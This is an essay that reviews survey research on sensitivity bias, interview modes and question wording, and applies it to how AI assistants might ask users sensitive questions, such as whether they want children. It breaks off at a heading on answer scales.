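# How AI Assistants Should Ask About Sensitive Personal Preferences

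## Why people hide or change answers about themselves

A question is sensitive if it feels intrusive or if an honest answer could bring embarrassment, disapproval or harm. Questions about sex, religion, money, health, family and politics are often sensitive, and people deal with them by declining to answer, softening the truth or giving a false answer. Survey researchers have long studied this problem because it distorts their statistics. It also matters for AI assistants, because they need to know what people want in order to plan or act for them, and people find some of their preferences hard to talk about.

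A user who does not want children, and has told nobody, might ask an assistant for help with a twenty-year plan covering savings, housing and a possible move abroad. Much of the plan depends on whether the user plans to have children, so the assistant needs to know. If it asks, the user may tell the truth, skip the question, or say what they usually tell relatives, such as "maybe one day". An assistant that takes that reply at face value will budget for school fees and a larger home that the user never expects to need.

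A user's true preference is what they actually want, which may differ from what they report. Any difference between the two is measurement error, and much of it comes from people forgetting, misreading the question or ticking the wrong box, not from embarrassment. Sensitivity bias is the systematic part of this error that arises because a question is sensitive.

### What makes a question sensitive

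Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common, depends largely on the situation and is more or less deliberate, with people editing their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. They also identified three sources of sensitivity, which Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, illustrates with examples. The first is intrusion, when a topic such as income or health feels too private to discuss, whatever the true answer is. The second is fear of disclosure, the worry that an answer will reach someone who can act on it and lead to a job loss, a family quarrel or a prosecution. The third is social disapproval, which arises when the honest answer breaks a norm.

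Intrusive questions can put off people who have nothing to hide. In the German General Social Survey, between 21% and 26% of respondents gave no household income in the three years that Krumpal reports, while at most 0.4% withheld their age. Researchers use the term "item nonresponse" for skipping a particular question while taking part in the rest of the survey. Social disapproval, by contrast, makes a question sensitive only for people with certain answers. Someone who has never shoplifted can say so without discomfort. Similarly, a user who hopes for three children may find a question about family plans a little nosy, while one who wants none may also find it risky, and an assistant can't tell from a refusal alone which user it is talking to.

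*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons for giving a false answer: material costs, social image and self-image. Material costs are tangible consequences such as a fine or a lost benefit. Social image is the wish to avoid other people's bad opinion. Self-image can distort an answer even when respondents are certain that nobody else will see it, because the honest answer conflicts with the kind of person they believe they are.

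All three motives could apply to the user in the example. Parents might withdraw their help with a house deposit, friends might think the user selfish, and the user may have grown up expecting to be a parent and not yet have given up the idea. What could help depends on the motive. A credible promise of confidentiality, or a chance to answer on a screen with no interviewer present, addresses worries about parents and friends but does little for someone who is avoiding admitting the answer to themselves.

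### Four conditions for sensitivity bias

A topic can be sensitive in one setting and harmless in another, so a list of taboo subjects is a poor guide to when people will misreport. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer a more exact test, which they call social reference theory. They suppose that each person has a true value on the trait in question and gives a reported value when someone asks. Sensitivity bias in a group is the reported rate minus the true rate, so a positive number means overreporting and a negative number means underreporting. For a given respondent, the theory holds, the bias occurs if and only if four things are present:

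1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning any person or organization, including oneself, whose reaction they are considering. The user may be thinking of a partner who shares the laptop, parents who will hear about the plan, or the company that runs the assistant.
2. The respondent believes that the referent can infer the answer, exactly or approximately. The partner would not need to read the conversation, since a savings plan with no child-related costs would give the answer away. An assistant that remembers the answer for later conversations creates more occasions for someone to see it.
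3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers silence. The user may be sure that their parents want grandchildren and have no idea what the company would like to hear.
4. The respondent believes that failing to give the preferred answer carries a cost, to themselves or to others. Here the cost might be an argument, a separation or the lost deposit.

On this account, the user's parents and partner are likely sources of bias, but the company may not be unless the user suspects it will pass the answer on. Because every condition is necessary for bias, removing any one is enough to prevent it. An assistant that cannot change what the parents hope for may still be able to keep the answer out of a document they will read.

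A related model gives some support to the rule that every condition is necessary. In the version Krumpal describes, the bias is the product of three factors: the desire for approval, the perceived lack of privacy, and the belief that different answers will bring different reactions. If any factor is zero, the bias disappears. A survey study of racial attitudes found the three-way interaction this model predicts. Because that is one study on one topic, the four-part theory is best treated as an organized set of questions to ask about a situation.

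All four conditions concern what the respondent believes. Users will answer frankly if they trust the system and guardedly if they don't, whether or not it is secure, so frank answers are not evidence that disclosure was safe. Beliefs also differ between people in the same situation. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a survey programme in African countries, varied widely in who they thought was sponsoring it.

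The evidence is mixed on how realistic the example's beliefs about preferred answers and negative consequences are. *Childfree* usually describes people who have decided that they do not want children. Three experiments reported in *Evidence of a negative bias toward people who are childfree by choice* (2025), with a total of 1,218 participants, found a negative bias toward this group. In an earlier study, summarized in *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)*, college students rated women's warmth on a five-point scale, giving mothers an average of 4.07 and childfree women 3.09. However, when Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed Americans aged 50 and over without children, few said they had frequently felt pressure from family, friends or society to have them. Many of those surveyed had once wanted children, so this is only a loose check on what childfree people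 experience, but it is a reason for an assistant not to assume that every user finds the subject painful.

### Serving one user and learning about many

People collect answers to sensitive questions for two purposes, and a remedy for hidden or changed answers may suit only one of them. An assistant that serves a known user needs that user's own answer. A preference-learning system trains on many people's choices or ratings to predict and follow what people want, so it needs the overall pattern across the group to be right.

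The difference shows up in a standard formula for survey error that Krumpal gives. A person's answer on one occasion is the sum of three parts:

answer = true value + bias + random error

Averaging many answers cancels out random error but not bias, because bias shifts answers in the same direction. A researcher who knows the size of the bias from another source can subtract it from the group's average. Blair and colleagues point out that if two groups underreport to the same extent, the measured difference between them is still correct.

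None of this helps the assistant with its one user. It has only one or a few answers, and correcting a group average won't reveal whether this user's "maybe one day" is sincere. Some survey methods even encourage honesty by not recording each person's answer to the sensitive question. In a list experiment, for instance, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, and researchers estimate the group's rate by comparing lists with and without the sensitive item. A developer could use this method to estimate how many users want no children, but it wouldn't help an assistant decide whether to include school fees in one user's plan.

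Errors in group data eventually affect individuals. Neal and Neal (2022), in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, estimated from a representative sample in the United States that 21.64% of adults are childfree. If half of childfree users hid this from a system that learned from users' answers, the system would estimate a figure near 11%, and its default suggestions would suit childfree users less well, including those who had answered honestly.

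### How large the problem is

The most direct way to measure false answers is to compare what each person reports with a record of what that person did. Bursztyn and colleagues gathered only studies that made this individual comparison, because group totals can mislead. A survey might reach an unusual set of people, and totals cannot separate false negatives (denying something that is true of oneself) from false positives (reporting something that is not).

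Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, report an extreme field result from Uganda. They linked interviews with 3,383 businesses in Kampala to the registers of the two authorities that tax them. They tried to interview the person who knew most about each firm's taxes, succeeded in 87% of cases, and read out a standard explanation so that ignorance of the rules would not be mistaken for dishonesty. Records showed that 43% of the businesses had evaded tax, but only 9% of all businesses said they had when asked a direct question, one whose answer openly reveals the respondent's position. The false negative rate, the share of evaders who denied evasion, was 85%. Only 5% of compliant businesses wrongly reported evasion.

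Given these rates, a single denial was weak evidence that a business had not evaded tax. The overall evasion rate was 43%, and the figures imply that about 40% of the businesses that denied evading tax had done so.

Distortions were much smaller on other topics. The studies below all used direct questions, and some sampled only people already known to have done what they were asked about.

| Topic | Rate in records or tests | Rate reported | Share of those concerned who concealed it |
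|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion, businesses in Uganda | 43% | 9% | 85% |
| Social security fraud, known cases, face to face | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Criminal conviction, known cases | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Current smoking, female soldiers | 26% | 19% | 33% |
| Bankruptcy in the past year, known cases | 100% | 71% | 29% |
| Not voting, Norway, 1969–2021 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | 18% |
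| Receiving unemployment benefits, known cases | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Most errors made respondents look better. In Norway, 26% of non-voters claimed to have voted, while 1% of voters said they had not. Forgetting alone would not obviously produce such a lopsided pattern, and Bursztyn and colleagues take the asymmetry as their main evidence of social desirability, the tendency to give socially approved answers.

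Blair and colleagues reached a less worrying conclusion from list experiments. They searched for every one conducted up to the end of 2017 and analysed 264 in which researchers had expected misreporting, comparing each result with the answer to a direct question. Sensitivity biases were typically smaller than 10 percentage points. People underreported vote buying by 8 points on average and overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14. They overreported voting by an estimated 7 points, though the interval around that estimate included zero. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in answers about prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation.

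The contrast with the Ugandan figure arises partly because a false negative rate covers only people with something to hide, whereas Blair and colleagues measured the shift in a whole group's average. In the Norwegian elections, a quarter of non-voters gave a false answer, but non-voters were a small minority, so the reported rate of non-voting was only 3 points too low. A pollster could accept that error, but an assistant talking to one of those non-voters would have a one-in-four chance of hearing something false.

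The topics differ too. Collections of validated studies lean toward fraud, convictions and health, where records exist and an honest answer can harm the respondent. Political scientists have used list experiments mainly to study attitudes and conduct around elections. Even within politics, the bias is larger when respondents have more to lose, and it was largest when the question was about a government that could imprison them.

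List experiments are an imperfect measure of misreporting because people can also misreport in them or misunderstand them. In Uganda, the list format produced an evasion rate of 20%, compared with 9% from the direct question. Someone without access to the tax records would have inferred a bias of 11 points, when the true shortfall was 34. Some of the apparent gain was also spurious, because the share of compliant businesses counted as evaders rose from 5% to 16%. Markhof and colleagues found that their methods gave very different estimates but hardly differed in how many businesses they classified correctly. List experiments also don't address misreporting that protects self-image, since they hide nothing from the respondent. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a validation study and say that the cautious reading of their results rules out average biases of 10 or 15 points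 in most cases, but not smaller ones.

Comparisons between survey answers and records tend to overstate sensitivity bias, because a mismatch may have an innocent cause. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity accounts for at most a small part of such gaps and that faulty memory explains much of the rest. Comparisons between question formats can err in the other direction and badly understate sensitivity bias.

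Online surveys may be less prone to this problem than the older literature suggests. In *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, Bischof, Allinger and colleagues describe experiments in the United States and Denmark that tried to make respondents feel observed. Some of the treatments did, but even the answers most likely to be affected did not change. This is encouraging for assistants, which also ask their questions on a screen. But the finding may not apply to them, because an assistant's user may have to live with a plan based on the answer, while an anonymous survey respondent does not.

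### Behaviour leaves records and preferences do not

Nearly all the evidence from individual records concerns things people did. Taxes, votes and convictions are recorded, and smoking can be detected in blood. Bursztyn and colleagues note that no individual benchmarks exist for sexual behaviour or for racial and xenophobic attitudes, although other evidence points to bias there as well. A wish not to have children cannot be checked against records either. Neal and Neal observe that conventional fertility data cannot identify childfree adults, because the data show who has no children but not who wants none. People with the same record may have wanted different things. Among older adults without children surveyed by Pew Research Center, 38% said they had once wanted them, 32% said they had never wanted them, and 25% said they had not been sure.

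When a new question format raises the share of people who report a stigmatized preference, researchers have no register against which to check the extra reports. They often assume that higher figures reflect more honest answers, but the Ugandan results show that this assumption can fail.

People may also have no settled preference to report. Social reference theory assumes that each respondent has one true value, but Blair and colleagues say this assumption fails for people who hold no specific attitude, even if they would answer a survey question about it. Preferences about having children are often unsettled in this way. For *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences*, van Tintelen and Stulp (2024) surveyed 758 Dutch women aged 18 to 40 and asked those who named a preferred number of children how strongly they felt about it. About a third would rather not have more or fewer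 than that. The others would accept a different number, cared little about the number, or did not really know. The study also cites demographers who argue that people construct such preferences during the survey from whatever considerations come to mind. In earlier research it cites, about one woman in three changed her preferred family size within four years.

A clear answer can rest on weak conviction. *Multiple dimensions of uncertainty in fertility goals* (Badolato, Hayford and Guzzo, 2025) used a national survey of 41,492 American women to separate uncertainty about a goal, doubt about achieving it, and the strength of feeling behind it. Up to half of the women who intended to have children were unsure that they would. Among childless women who intended to have children, up to a quarter said they would not be bothered if they had none. The survey asked for a yes or no about intentions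 without offering "don't know", so some recorded intentions may seem firmer than they were.

The user in the example may well be an exception. In the Dutch survey, women who wanted no children were the most certain of their preference. Most childfree adults in Neal and Neal's sample said they had decided early in life, and Neal and Neal (2023) confirmed the pattern in a replication under the same title. So it is entirely plausible that the user is hiding a settled preference. But another user might say "maybe one day" and mean it, and the assistant would see the same answer from both. Reassurance about privacy could help the user who is hiding a decision, but further questions may lead an undecided user to form an answer they did not have before the assistant asked.

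## How answers change with who, or what, is asking

The user who wants no children might give one answer to a friendly interviewer on the telephone and another on a web page, even if the question is worded identically. Survey researchers call the channel used to ask and answer questions the survey's mode. In an interviewer-administered survey, a person reads the questions aloud and records the replies. In a self-administered survey, respondents read or hear the questions and enter their own answers on paper, a keypad or a screen. An AI assistant falls between the two because it replies to the user, but no person is listening.

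Studies of mode measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Comfort is how people feel about the experience, which researchers usually measure by asking them afterwards. Disclosure is how much people reveal, which can mean the number of embarrassing things they admit or the number of words they type. Accuracy is how closely their answers match the truth. The user in the example might enjoy a long conversation with an assistant, tell it about a divorce and a difficult childhood, and still say "maybe one day" about children. That conversation would score well on comfort and disclosure but badly on accuracy.

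### What changes when nobody is listening

An interviewer is a social referent who hears the answer at once and may react to it, if only by pausing. Letting respondents enter their own answers removes the interviewer and the small embarrassment of telling a stranger something awkward, but it doesn't remove the people who will see the consequences of the answer. The user in the example cares mainly about their parents' opinion, which still matters when the user types to an assistant instead of telling a stranger.

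Typing or tapping an answer also keeps it from people nearby. Someone on the phone in a shared flat has to say "no, I don't want children" aloud, while someone filling in a form can tap a box. A voice assistant lacks this advantage, and a screen has it only while nobody is looking over the user's shoulder.

Without an interviewer, respondents also set their own pace. Silence is noticeable on the telephone, and people may fill it with whatever they usually say. On a form, they can reread the question, think about it, or leave and come back. The extra time probably helps people who need to remember or decide, but it also lets others compose a more presentable answer, so slower answers aren't necessarily more honest.

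Offering privacy only to people who request it does not have the same effect. In 1971, interviewers for Norway's local election survey visited people at home, and anyone who preferred not to tell the interviewer an answer could send it to the statistics office in writing. Kleven and Bergseteren (2023) explain in *Ulike innsamlingsmåter i Velgerundersøkelsen 2019*, a Statistics Norway report on survey modes, that such offers fell short because respondents just as often never mentioned that a question was sensitive and gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. An assistant that asks users to speak up when a question is too personal also depends on their willingness to say so.

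The evidence that self-administration increases disclosure is fairly consistent, especially for drug use. Rogers, Miller and Turner (1998), in *Effects of interview mode on bias in survey measurements of drug use*, cite three studies in which self-administered questionnaires substantially increased reports of drug use. An experiment with questions on abortion, sexual behaviour and illicit drugs helps isolate the cause. The researchers varied five things: whether the interviewer was a nurse, whether the interview took place at home, which topic came first, whether data were collected on paper or by computer, and whether the respondent or the interviewer administered the questions. Self-administration had the most consistent effect. Letting respondents answer without telling anyone seems to have mattered more reliably than having a nurse conduct the interview.

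Rogers and colleagues assume that the higher figures are more accurate. That is reasonable for drug use, since few people have a reason to invent a habit. It is less safe for preferences, because an undecided user might tick "no children" on a form only because it is the closest option.

*Sensitive questions in surveys* links misreporting partly to whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report, so the gain from more privacy should also vary between users. A test of two ways of asking across all of an assistant's users might show a small average difference and hide a large one among the users who needed privacy.

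### Other people in the room

Bystanders can affect answers as much as interviewers can, making people more or less willing to disclose depending on who is present. In a survey that included questions about illicit drug use, people were less willing to report it when a parent or another adult other than their spouse was present, but married respondents reported more drug use when their spouse was there. This suggested that answers depend on how much the bystander already knows and how much the answer matters to them. It is awkward to deny past drug use in front of a spouse who knows about it, whereas telling a parent who doesn't know can have consequences.

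The same survey found no evidence that written answer sheets protect people from these effects. A respondent with a parent across the table may worry that the parent will read the sheet or ask about it later. In many large surveys, the interviewer now gives the respondent a laptop and headphones for the sensitive questions and waits in the room. The interviewer's behaviour during the wait may still influence the answers.

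An assistant usually cannot tell who else is present. If the user doesn't want children and their partner already knows, the user may answer more frankly when the couple plan together than when planning alone. If the user's mother is helping with the house purchase, the user may say "maybe one day" however carefully the assistant asks. It is better to let the user choose when to discuss the question than to assume that a question on a screen is private.

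### Answers checked against records

More disclosure makes answers more accurate only if the extra admissions are true, and researchers can check this in few experiments that compare survey modes. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) could check it in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* because they surveyed recent university graduates about their academic experiences and had the university's records. They asked about both things graduates might be proud of and things they might prefer to hide.

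Kreuter and colleagues randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interview with a person, an automated telephone system, or a web survey. Automated telephone systems play recorded questions and typically take answers from the keypad. Random assignment matters because people who choose a web survey may differ from people who choose a telephone call. The records also let the researchers tell whether results differed between modes because graduates answered more honestly in some of them or because different graduates agreed to take part.

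Graduates who answered on the web reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results from the automated telephone system fell in between. That system had no human listener either, so the absence of an interviewer cannot fully explain the web's advantage. A recorded voice still sets the pace and may still feel a little like a conversation, but the experiment was not designed to separate these possible explanations.

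Whether graduates considered a question about their academic performance sensitive depended on both their record and the mode in which they were asked. An assistant therefore has some control over how sensitive its questions feel.

This is the best evidence here that changing the survey mode can make answers more accurate, though it comes from recent graduates answering questions about facts in a university's files. A later analysis of alumni survey data, *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, examines the link between not answering and answering falsely.

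Automated calls can lose more respondents than human interviewers do, and accuracy figures for completed answers don't capture this loss. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which 24% of respondents broke off an automated telephone survey, compared with 2% with a human interviewer. If the people who hang up are the ones with something to hide, the group estimate could be wrong even when the remaining answers are accurate.

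Comparisons with records do not always favour computer interviews, either. In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues compiled, people known to have committed social security fraud admitted it less often in a computer interview than face to face. This is probably because they feared losing benefits more than an interviewer's disapproval, and a computer does not reassure people about who will receive their data. The user who fears losing help with a house deposit is in a similar position.

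### The Norwegian election experiment

Kleven and Bergseteren tested a smaller difference in mode during the survey of Norway's 2019 local elections. They asked one random group to answer by telephone and another to answer on the web, then compared each person's answer about voting with the electoral roll. The table gives their results, along with answers about trust in the municipal council. The second row is calculated from their figures.

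| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely said they had voted, share of all respondents | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Falsely said they had voted, share of non-voters | 18% | 13% |
| Falsely said they had not voted, share of all respondents | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| High trust in the council | 48% | 35% |
| Low trust in the council | 9% | 20% |
| Low trust, non-voters only | 14% | 31% |
| Low trust, voters only | 7% | 14% |

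False claims of voting were more common by telephone than on the web, as expected, but the numbers are small (about 49 of 1,160 people by telephone and 28 of 1,013 on the web). Among people who had not switched modes, the gap narrowed to 4.0% against 3.1%. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the overreporting as significantly higher by telephone. Kleven and Bergseteren are more cautious. When they looked only at non-voters and adjusted for background and switching, the odds of a truthful answer were 39% lower by telephone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 3% higher. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the web reduces false claims.

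It shows more clearly that much of the problem remains when people answer without an interviewer. Roughly one non-voter in eight gave a false answer on the web. Some may have misremembered, and others may have wanted to think of themselves as voters. Item nonresponse was also higher on the web, although similar shares in both modes said "don't know" or declined to answer.

The gaps were much larger for attitudes. Telephone respondents were 13 points more likely to express high trust in the council and about 18 points more likely to say they felt very strongly attached to Norway. Kleven and Bergseteren conclude that mode matters less for facts and behaviour than for attitudes and hypothetical questions. A wish about having children is closer to an attitude, so mode may affect answers about it more than the small difference in reported voting suggests.

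No register of trust exists to check the answers against, however, so nobody can say which set was more accurate. Telephone respondents may have been trying to please the interviewer. They may also have picked the last option they heard to save effort. On the trust and attachment scales, the last option was the most favourable. Kleven and Bergseteren think both contributed.

The last two rows of the table show that the mode affected voters and non-voters differently. On the web, non-voters were 17 points more likely than voters to express low trust, while by telephone the gap was 7 points. A preference-learning system that pooled spoken and typed answers from many people could misjudge how groups differ. If older users mostly spoke and younger users mostly typed, it might attribute to age a difference that came from the mode. Developers can reduce this risk by recording how each answer was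 given and comparing people who answered in the same mode.

### Machines that hold a conversation

Automated telephone systems and web forms respond to an answer only by moving to the next question. Researchers began testing more sociable machines well before the current generation of language models. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) reported that virtual humans, computer-generated characters that conduct interviews, increased people's willingness to disclose. The phrase "It's only a computer" in the paper's title refers to the supposed advantage that people can talk to a machine that responds to what they say but, they believe, does not judge them.

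If that explanation is right, making the machine seem more human should weaken the effect, and some later work suggests it does. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of research on conversational interfaces, Cox (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice with no body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another study, people were more willing to disclose to something called an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". People also disclose more if they already believe machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Cox acknowledges that studies conflict on how a chatbot's social presence affects disclosure.

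People also reveal more when a chatbot first reveals something about itself, according to several studies in the review. This technique is a poor way to ask about children, because the assistant would have to invent a family life or a wish for one.

People who disclose more to a chatbot may not be answering more honestly. In an experiment, Rhim and colleagues (2022) found that more conversational survey chatbots drew more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review of AI voice interviewers. A friendly chatbot may encourage people to talk but also make them want to impress it. The user in the example might write it a warm paragraph about nieces and nephews, revealing far more than a ticked box would, and still give a false answer about wanting children. This is a reason to measure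 honesty separately from disclosure, but the extra bias was too small to be a reason to avoid conversation altogether.

### Interviewers built on language models

Most recent studies of AI interviewers measure comfort, and the results are generally favourable. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to a machine rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear, impartial and compassionate, with compassion scoring lowest. Such ratings show only that people found the interview acceptable. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), in which an AI interviewed people about their working methods, states that its follow-up questionnaire supports claims about comfort and clarity but not about the depth or accuracy of what participants said.

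Comfort ratings also come from the people who stay in the conversation. Leybzon and colleagues used an AI telephone interviewer to call 104 members of an American survey panel who had agreed to telephone surveys and had not opted out of automated ones. Seventy answered. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself, and 30 finished the survey. A human interviewer later asked 24 participants about the experience, none of whom had hung up during the introduction. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. That is slightly awkward to tell a human interviewer, so the true share might be higher among those who took part.

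Several of the researchers who report these results have a commercial interest in them. Three of the seven members of Leybzon's team work for VKL Research, which developed the interviewer, and the others work for the survey company SSRS. The same three VKL employees and a university professor wrote the Tirumala review. It lists sensitive topics such as money and sexuality among the cases where AI interviewers may be particularly useful. That may be correct, but the evidence comes mainly from older research on automated surveys and from comfort ratings, not from checks on the answers AI interviewers obtain.

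Direct comparisons with human interviewers are rarer and have looked at disclosure. *AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned 40 people to a text interview with either a trained human or an AI, and told them which it was. Participants were no more talkative with the AI, but its interviews produced substantially more text in total because it wrote questions faster and so asked more of them.

The answers were no more informative. On a five-point scale of specificity, human-led interviews averaged 3.8 and AI-led interviews 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same interviews in more detail, reports an AI average of 3.6 and relevance scores of 4.9 for both groups. The sample was too small to rule out a half-point advantage for the human interviewers. Neither score measures truthfulness, since a detailed and relevant lie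 would score well on both.

Less social pressure can even make answers shallower. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system interview 15 university students about their use of AI, then discussed the experience with each of them. The students said they felt less social pressure with the machine and elaborated less. Their typical answer was about as long with the machine (18.4 words) as with the researcher (18.6), so word counts alone would not have shown this. The study had no proper comparison group and the topic was not very sensitive, but the result makes sense, because someone who feels no obligation to an interviewer has less reason to make an effort as well as to lie.

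The interviewer's own behaviour contributed. It asked for more detail about something the student had just said in only 21 of its 428 turns. Although it was instructed to ask one question at a time, it asked several at once in more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question, and students often answered the first and ignored the rest. The system used a model from mid-2025, and Zhang and colleagues regard these proportions as describing only that version.

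They also noticed that the system often evaluated answers when it acknowledged them. Praise can keep a conversation going, but it can also suggest which answers the interviewer prefers. If an assistant responds to "I'd love a big family" with "That's wonderful!" and to "I'm not sure about children" with a plain "Okay", it has itself created one of the conditions for sensitivity bias.

### Accuracy remains mostly untested

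None of these studies randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a plain form, asked about a sensitive topic, and checked the answers against records. *Disclose with Care* (2026) randomly assigned 188 people, but only to three versions of an interview chatbot with different privacy controls. Repeating the alumni study by Kreuter and colleagues with an AI interviewer as a fourth mode would be much more informative. Until then, claims that people are more honest with AI interviewers are based on how comfortable people are, how much they disclose, and an analogy with web forms.

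AI interviewers can also introduce errors into honest answers. In the first trial by Leybzon and colleagues, some respondents answered "liberal" when the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", and the system chose "somewhat liberal" without checking. The developers then changed the system to ask in such cases. Tirumala and colleagues report that real-time speech recognition gets about 11% of words wrong on average. An assistant could similarly misrecord a sincere "maybe one day" as "plans to have children".

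When an assistant needs one sensitive fact, the evidence favours a plain written question over a chatty or spoken one. The assistant could pause the conversation, show a few options to tap, and acknowledge whichever one the user picks in the same neutral way. Cox similarly suggests that chatbots could use multiple-choice replies, and notes that people may not want more capable and personalized responses when disclosing sensitive emotional information. The assistant can return to conversation afterwards, when the user may want to explain their choice or talk it through if they're undecided. It should also show the user what it recorded, because misunderstandings can still happen with a form, even though it spares people an interviewer's reaction.

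## How wording and response options change answers

Survey designers can change a question's preamble, its assumptions, its response options, the questions before it, whose behaviour or wishes it concerns, and any promise of confidentiality. They make these changes to weaken one or more of the motives for misreporting (avoiding material harm, and protecting social image or self-image), but any of the changes can backfire.

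Wording that makes every answer easy to give can closely resemble wording that suggests a particular answer. An assistant that says "Some people want children, some don't and some aren't sure" makes all three answers easier to give, while one that says "Plenty of people are happier without children" suggests not wanting them. Both sentences might raise the share of users who say they don't want children, so developers can't judge wording by that share alone. They also need to know whether users who want children, or haven't decided, would find it just as easy to say so.

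### Forgiving preambles

A forgiving preamble presents awkward answers as common or understandable. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend it mainly for self-image, because people may find it easier to admit something if the question implies that many others could say the same. It may also help with social image by suggesting that the answer won't shock anyone. It doesn't reduce material costs, such as the money a user would lose if their parents learned the answer and withdrew a house deposit.

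Evidence that supportive wording helps people answer sensitive questions is mixed. Catania and colleagues (1996), in *Effects of Interviewer Gender, Interviewer Choice, and Item Wording on Responses*, surveyed 2,030 adults aged 18 to 49 by telephone. They compared standard questions about sexual behaviour with versions supportive of behaviour people might see as abnormal. Respondents had an interviewer of the same gender, had one of the opposite gender, or chose the interviewer's gender themselves. Supportive wording helped people respond on several sensitive topics, but its effect often depended on the interviewer. The changes in wording and interviewers narrowed some gaps between men's and women's reports but not others. Men's and women's totals for heterosexual sex should roughly match, so a narrower gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that the answers were better.

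Bursztyn and colleagues summarize four later studies, which point in different directions:

- Belli and colleagues (2006) offered face-saving answers to a question about voting, and people's reports became modestly more accurate.
- Peter and Valkenburg (2011) put a forgiving introduction before questions about the use of sexual media and found no overall effect. Reports did rise among people who scored high on a scale of social desirability.
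- Näher and Krumpal (2012) asked people online about voting, cheating on a partner, drink-driving and taking antidepressants. Forgiving language made no consistent difference compared with a plain direct question, and neither did a permissive or restrictive context.
- Kaplan and Yu (2015) found that forgiving wording in short hypothetical stories made the subject seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers.

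Only the voting study is evidence of greater accuracy, and it changed the answer options, not the introduction. A face-saving option in a question about voting might be "I usually vote, but didn't this time". In a question about having children, it might be "No plans at the moment", which is easier to choose than "I don't want children". But undecided users could choose it too, so the assistant couldn't tell them apart from users who don't want children.

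*Randomized experimental testing of new survey approaches to improve abortion reporting* (Lindberg, Maddow-Zimet and colleagues, 2022) tested several changes in an online survey of 6,536 people in the United States, with discouraging results. Lindberg had previously estimated that women reported only 30% to 40% of their abortions in three national surveys, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In the control version, taken from one of those surveys, respondents read an acknowledgment that some people are reluctant to report pregnancies, then were asked how many of their own had ended in birth, miscarriage and abortion.

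| Wording | Share reporting an abortion |
|---|---|
| Control | 17% |
| New introduction about helping other women | 14% |
| Yes or no first, then the number | 17% |
| Abortion before miscarriage | 18% |
| Abortion in a list of health care received | 14% |
| Friends' and relatives' abortions first | 16% |

None of the changes significantly increased reporting. Lindberg and colleagues designed the study to detect increases of about five percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. The control also had a sympathetic introduction, so the experiment did not compare introductions with and without sympathy.

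In earlier interviews, respondents had preferred the introduction about helping others over the alternatives and liked the list of health care best of all the approaches. These two versions produced the lowest figures in the table. The differences may be due to chance, but they show why a developer shouldn't choose a question just because users say they like it.

Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping any preamble under about 25 words and leaving out moral terms such as "responsible". A long or solemn introduction to a question about children could make a user wonder what is wrong with the answer they were about to give.

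### Questions that take something for granted

"How often do you smoke?" presumes that the respondent smokes, while "Have you ever smoked?" doesn't. Designers use presuming questions to make respondents worry less about how they look, because a smoker can give a number without having to admit to the habit. But a non-smoker has to contradict the question, and some will instead accept the premise to be agreeable or save effort, which creates false positives.

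The abortion experiment included a mild version of this comparison. One version asked for the number of abortions, with zero as an option, which presumes a little more than the yes-or-no question in the other version. Respondents had said in interviews that they preferred yes or no because they feared being judged for having had several abortions. Yet 17% reported an abortion in each version.

A single adjective can imply which answer is expected. *Cognitive testing of an instrument to evaluate acceptability and use* describes the development of a questionnaire about HIV-prevention products for women. The researchers first asked, "How easy is the [study product] to use?", and every participant chose "very easy". When they replaced "easy" with "difficult", later participants gave a wider range of answers. The test was small and nobody could check which answers were right, but researchers learn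 very little from a question that everyone answers the same way.

The same questionnaire originally combined vaginal and anal sex in one question. Women who had only had vaginal sex were embarrassed to answer it, and this eased once the researchers split the question in two. An assistant could make a similar mistake by asking about "children or fertility treatment" together. Someone happy to discuss children might not want to discuss fertility treatment, and the assistant wouldn't know which topic had caused the discomfort.

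Questions that presume something about the user are probably riskier when they ask about preferences than when they ask about behaviour. Someone who has never smoked can reject the premise of "How much do you smoke?" because they know it is false. A user who hasn't decided whether to have children may have no such certainty, so they might answer "How many would you like?" with "two" based on a vague feeling, and the assistant could record that as a plan.

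### Answer scales

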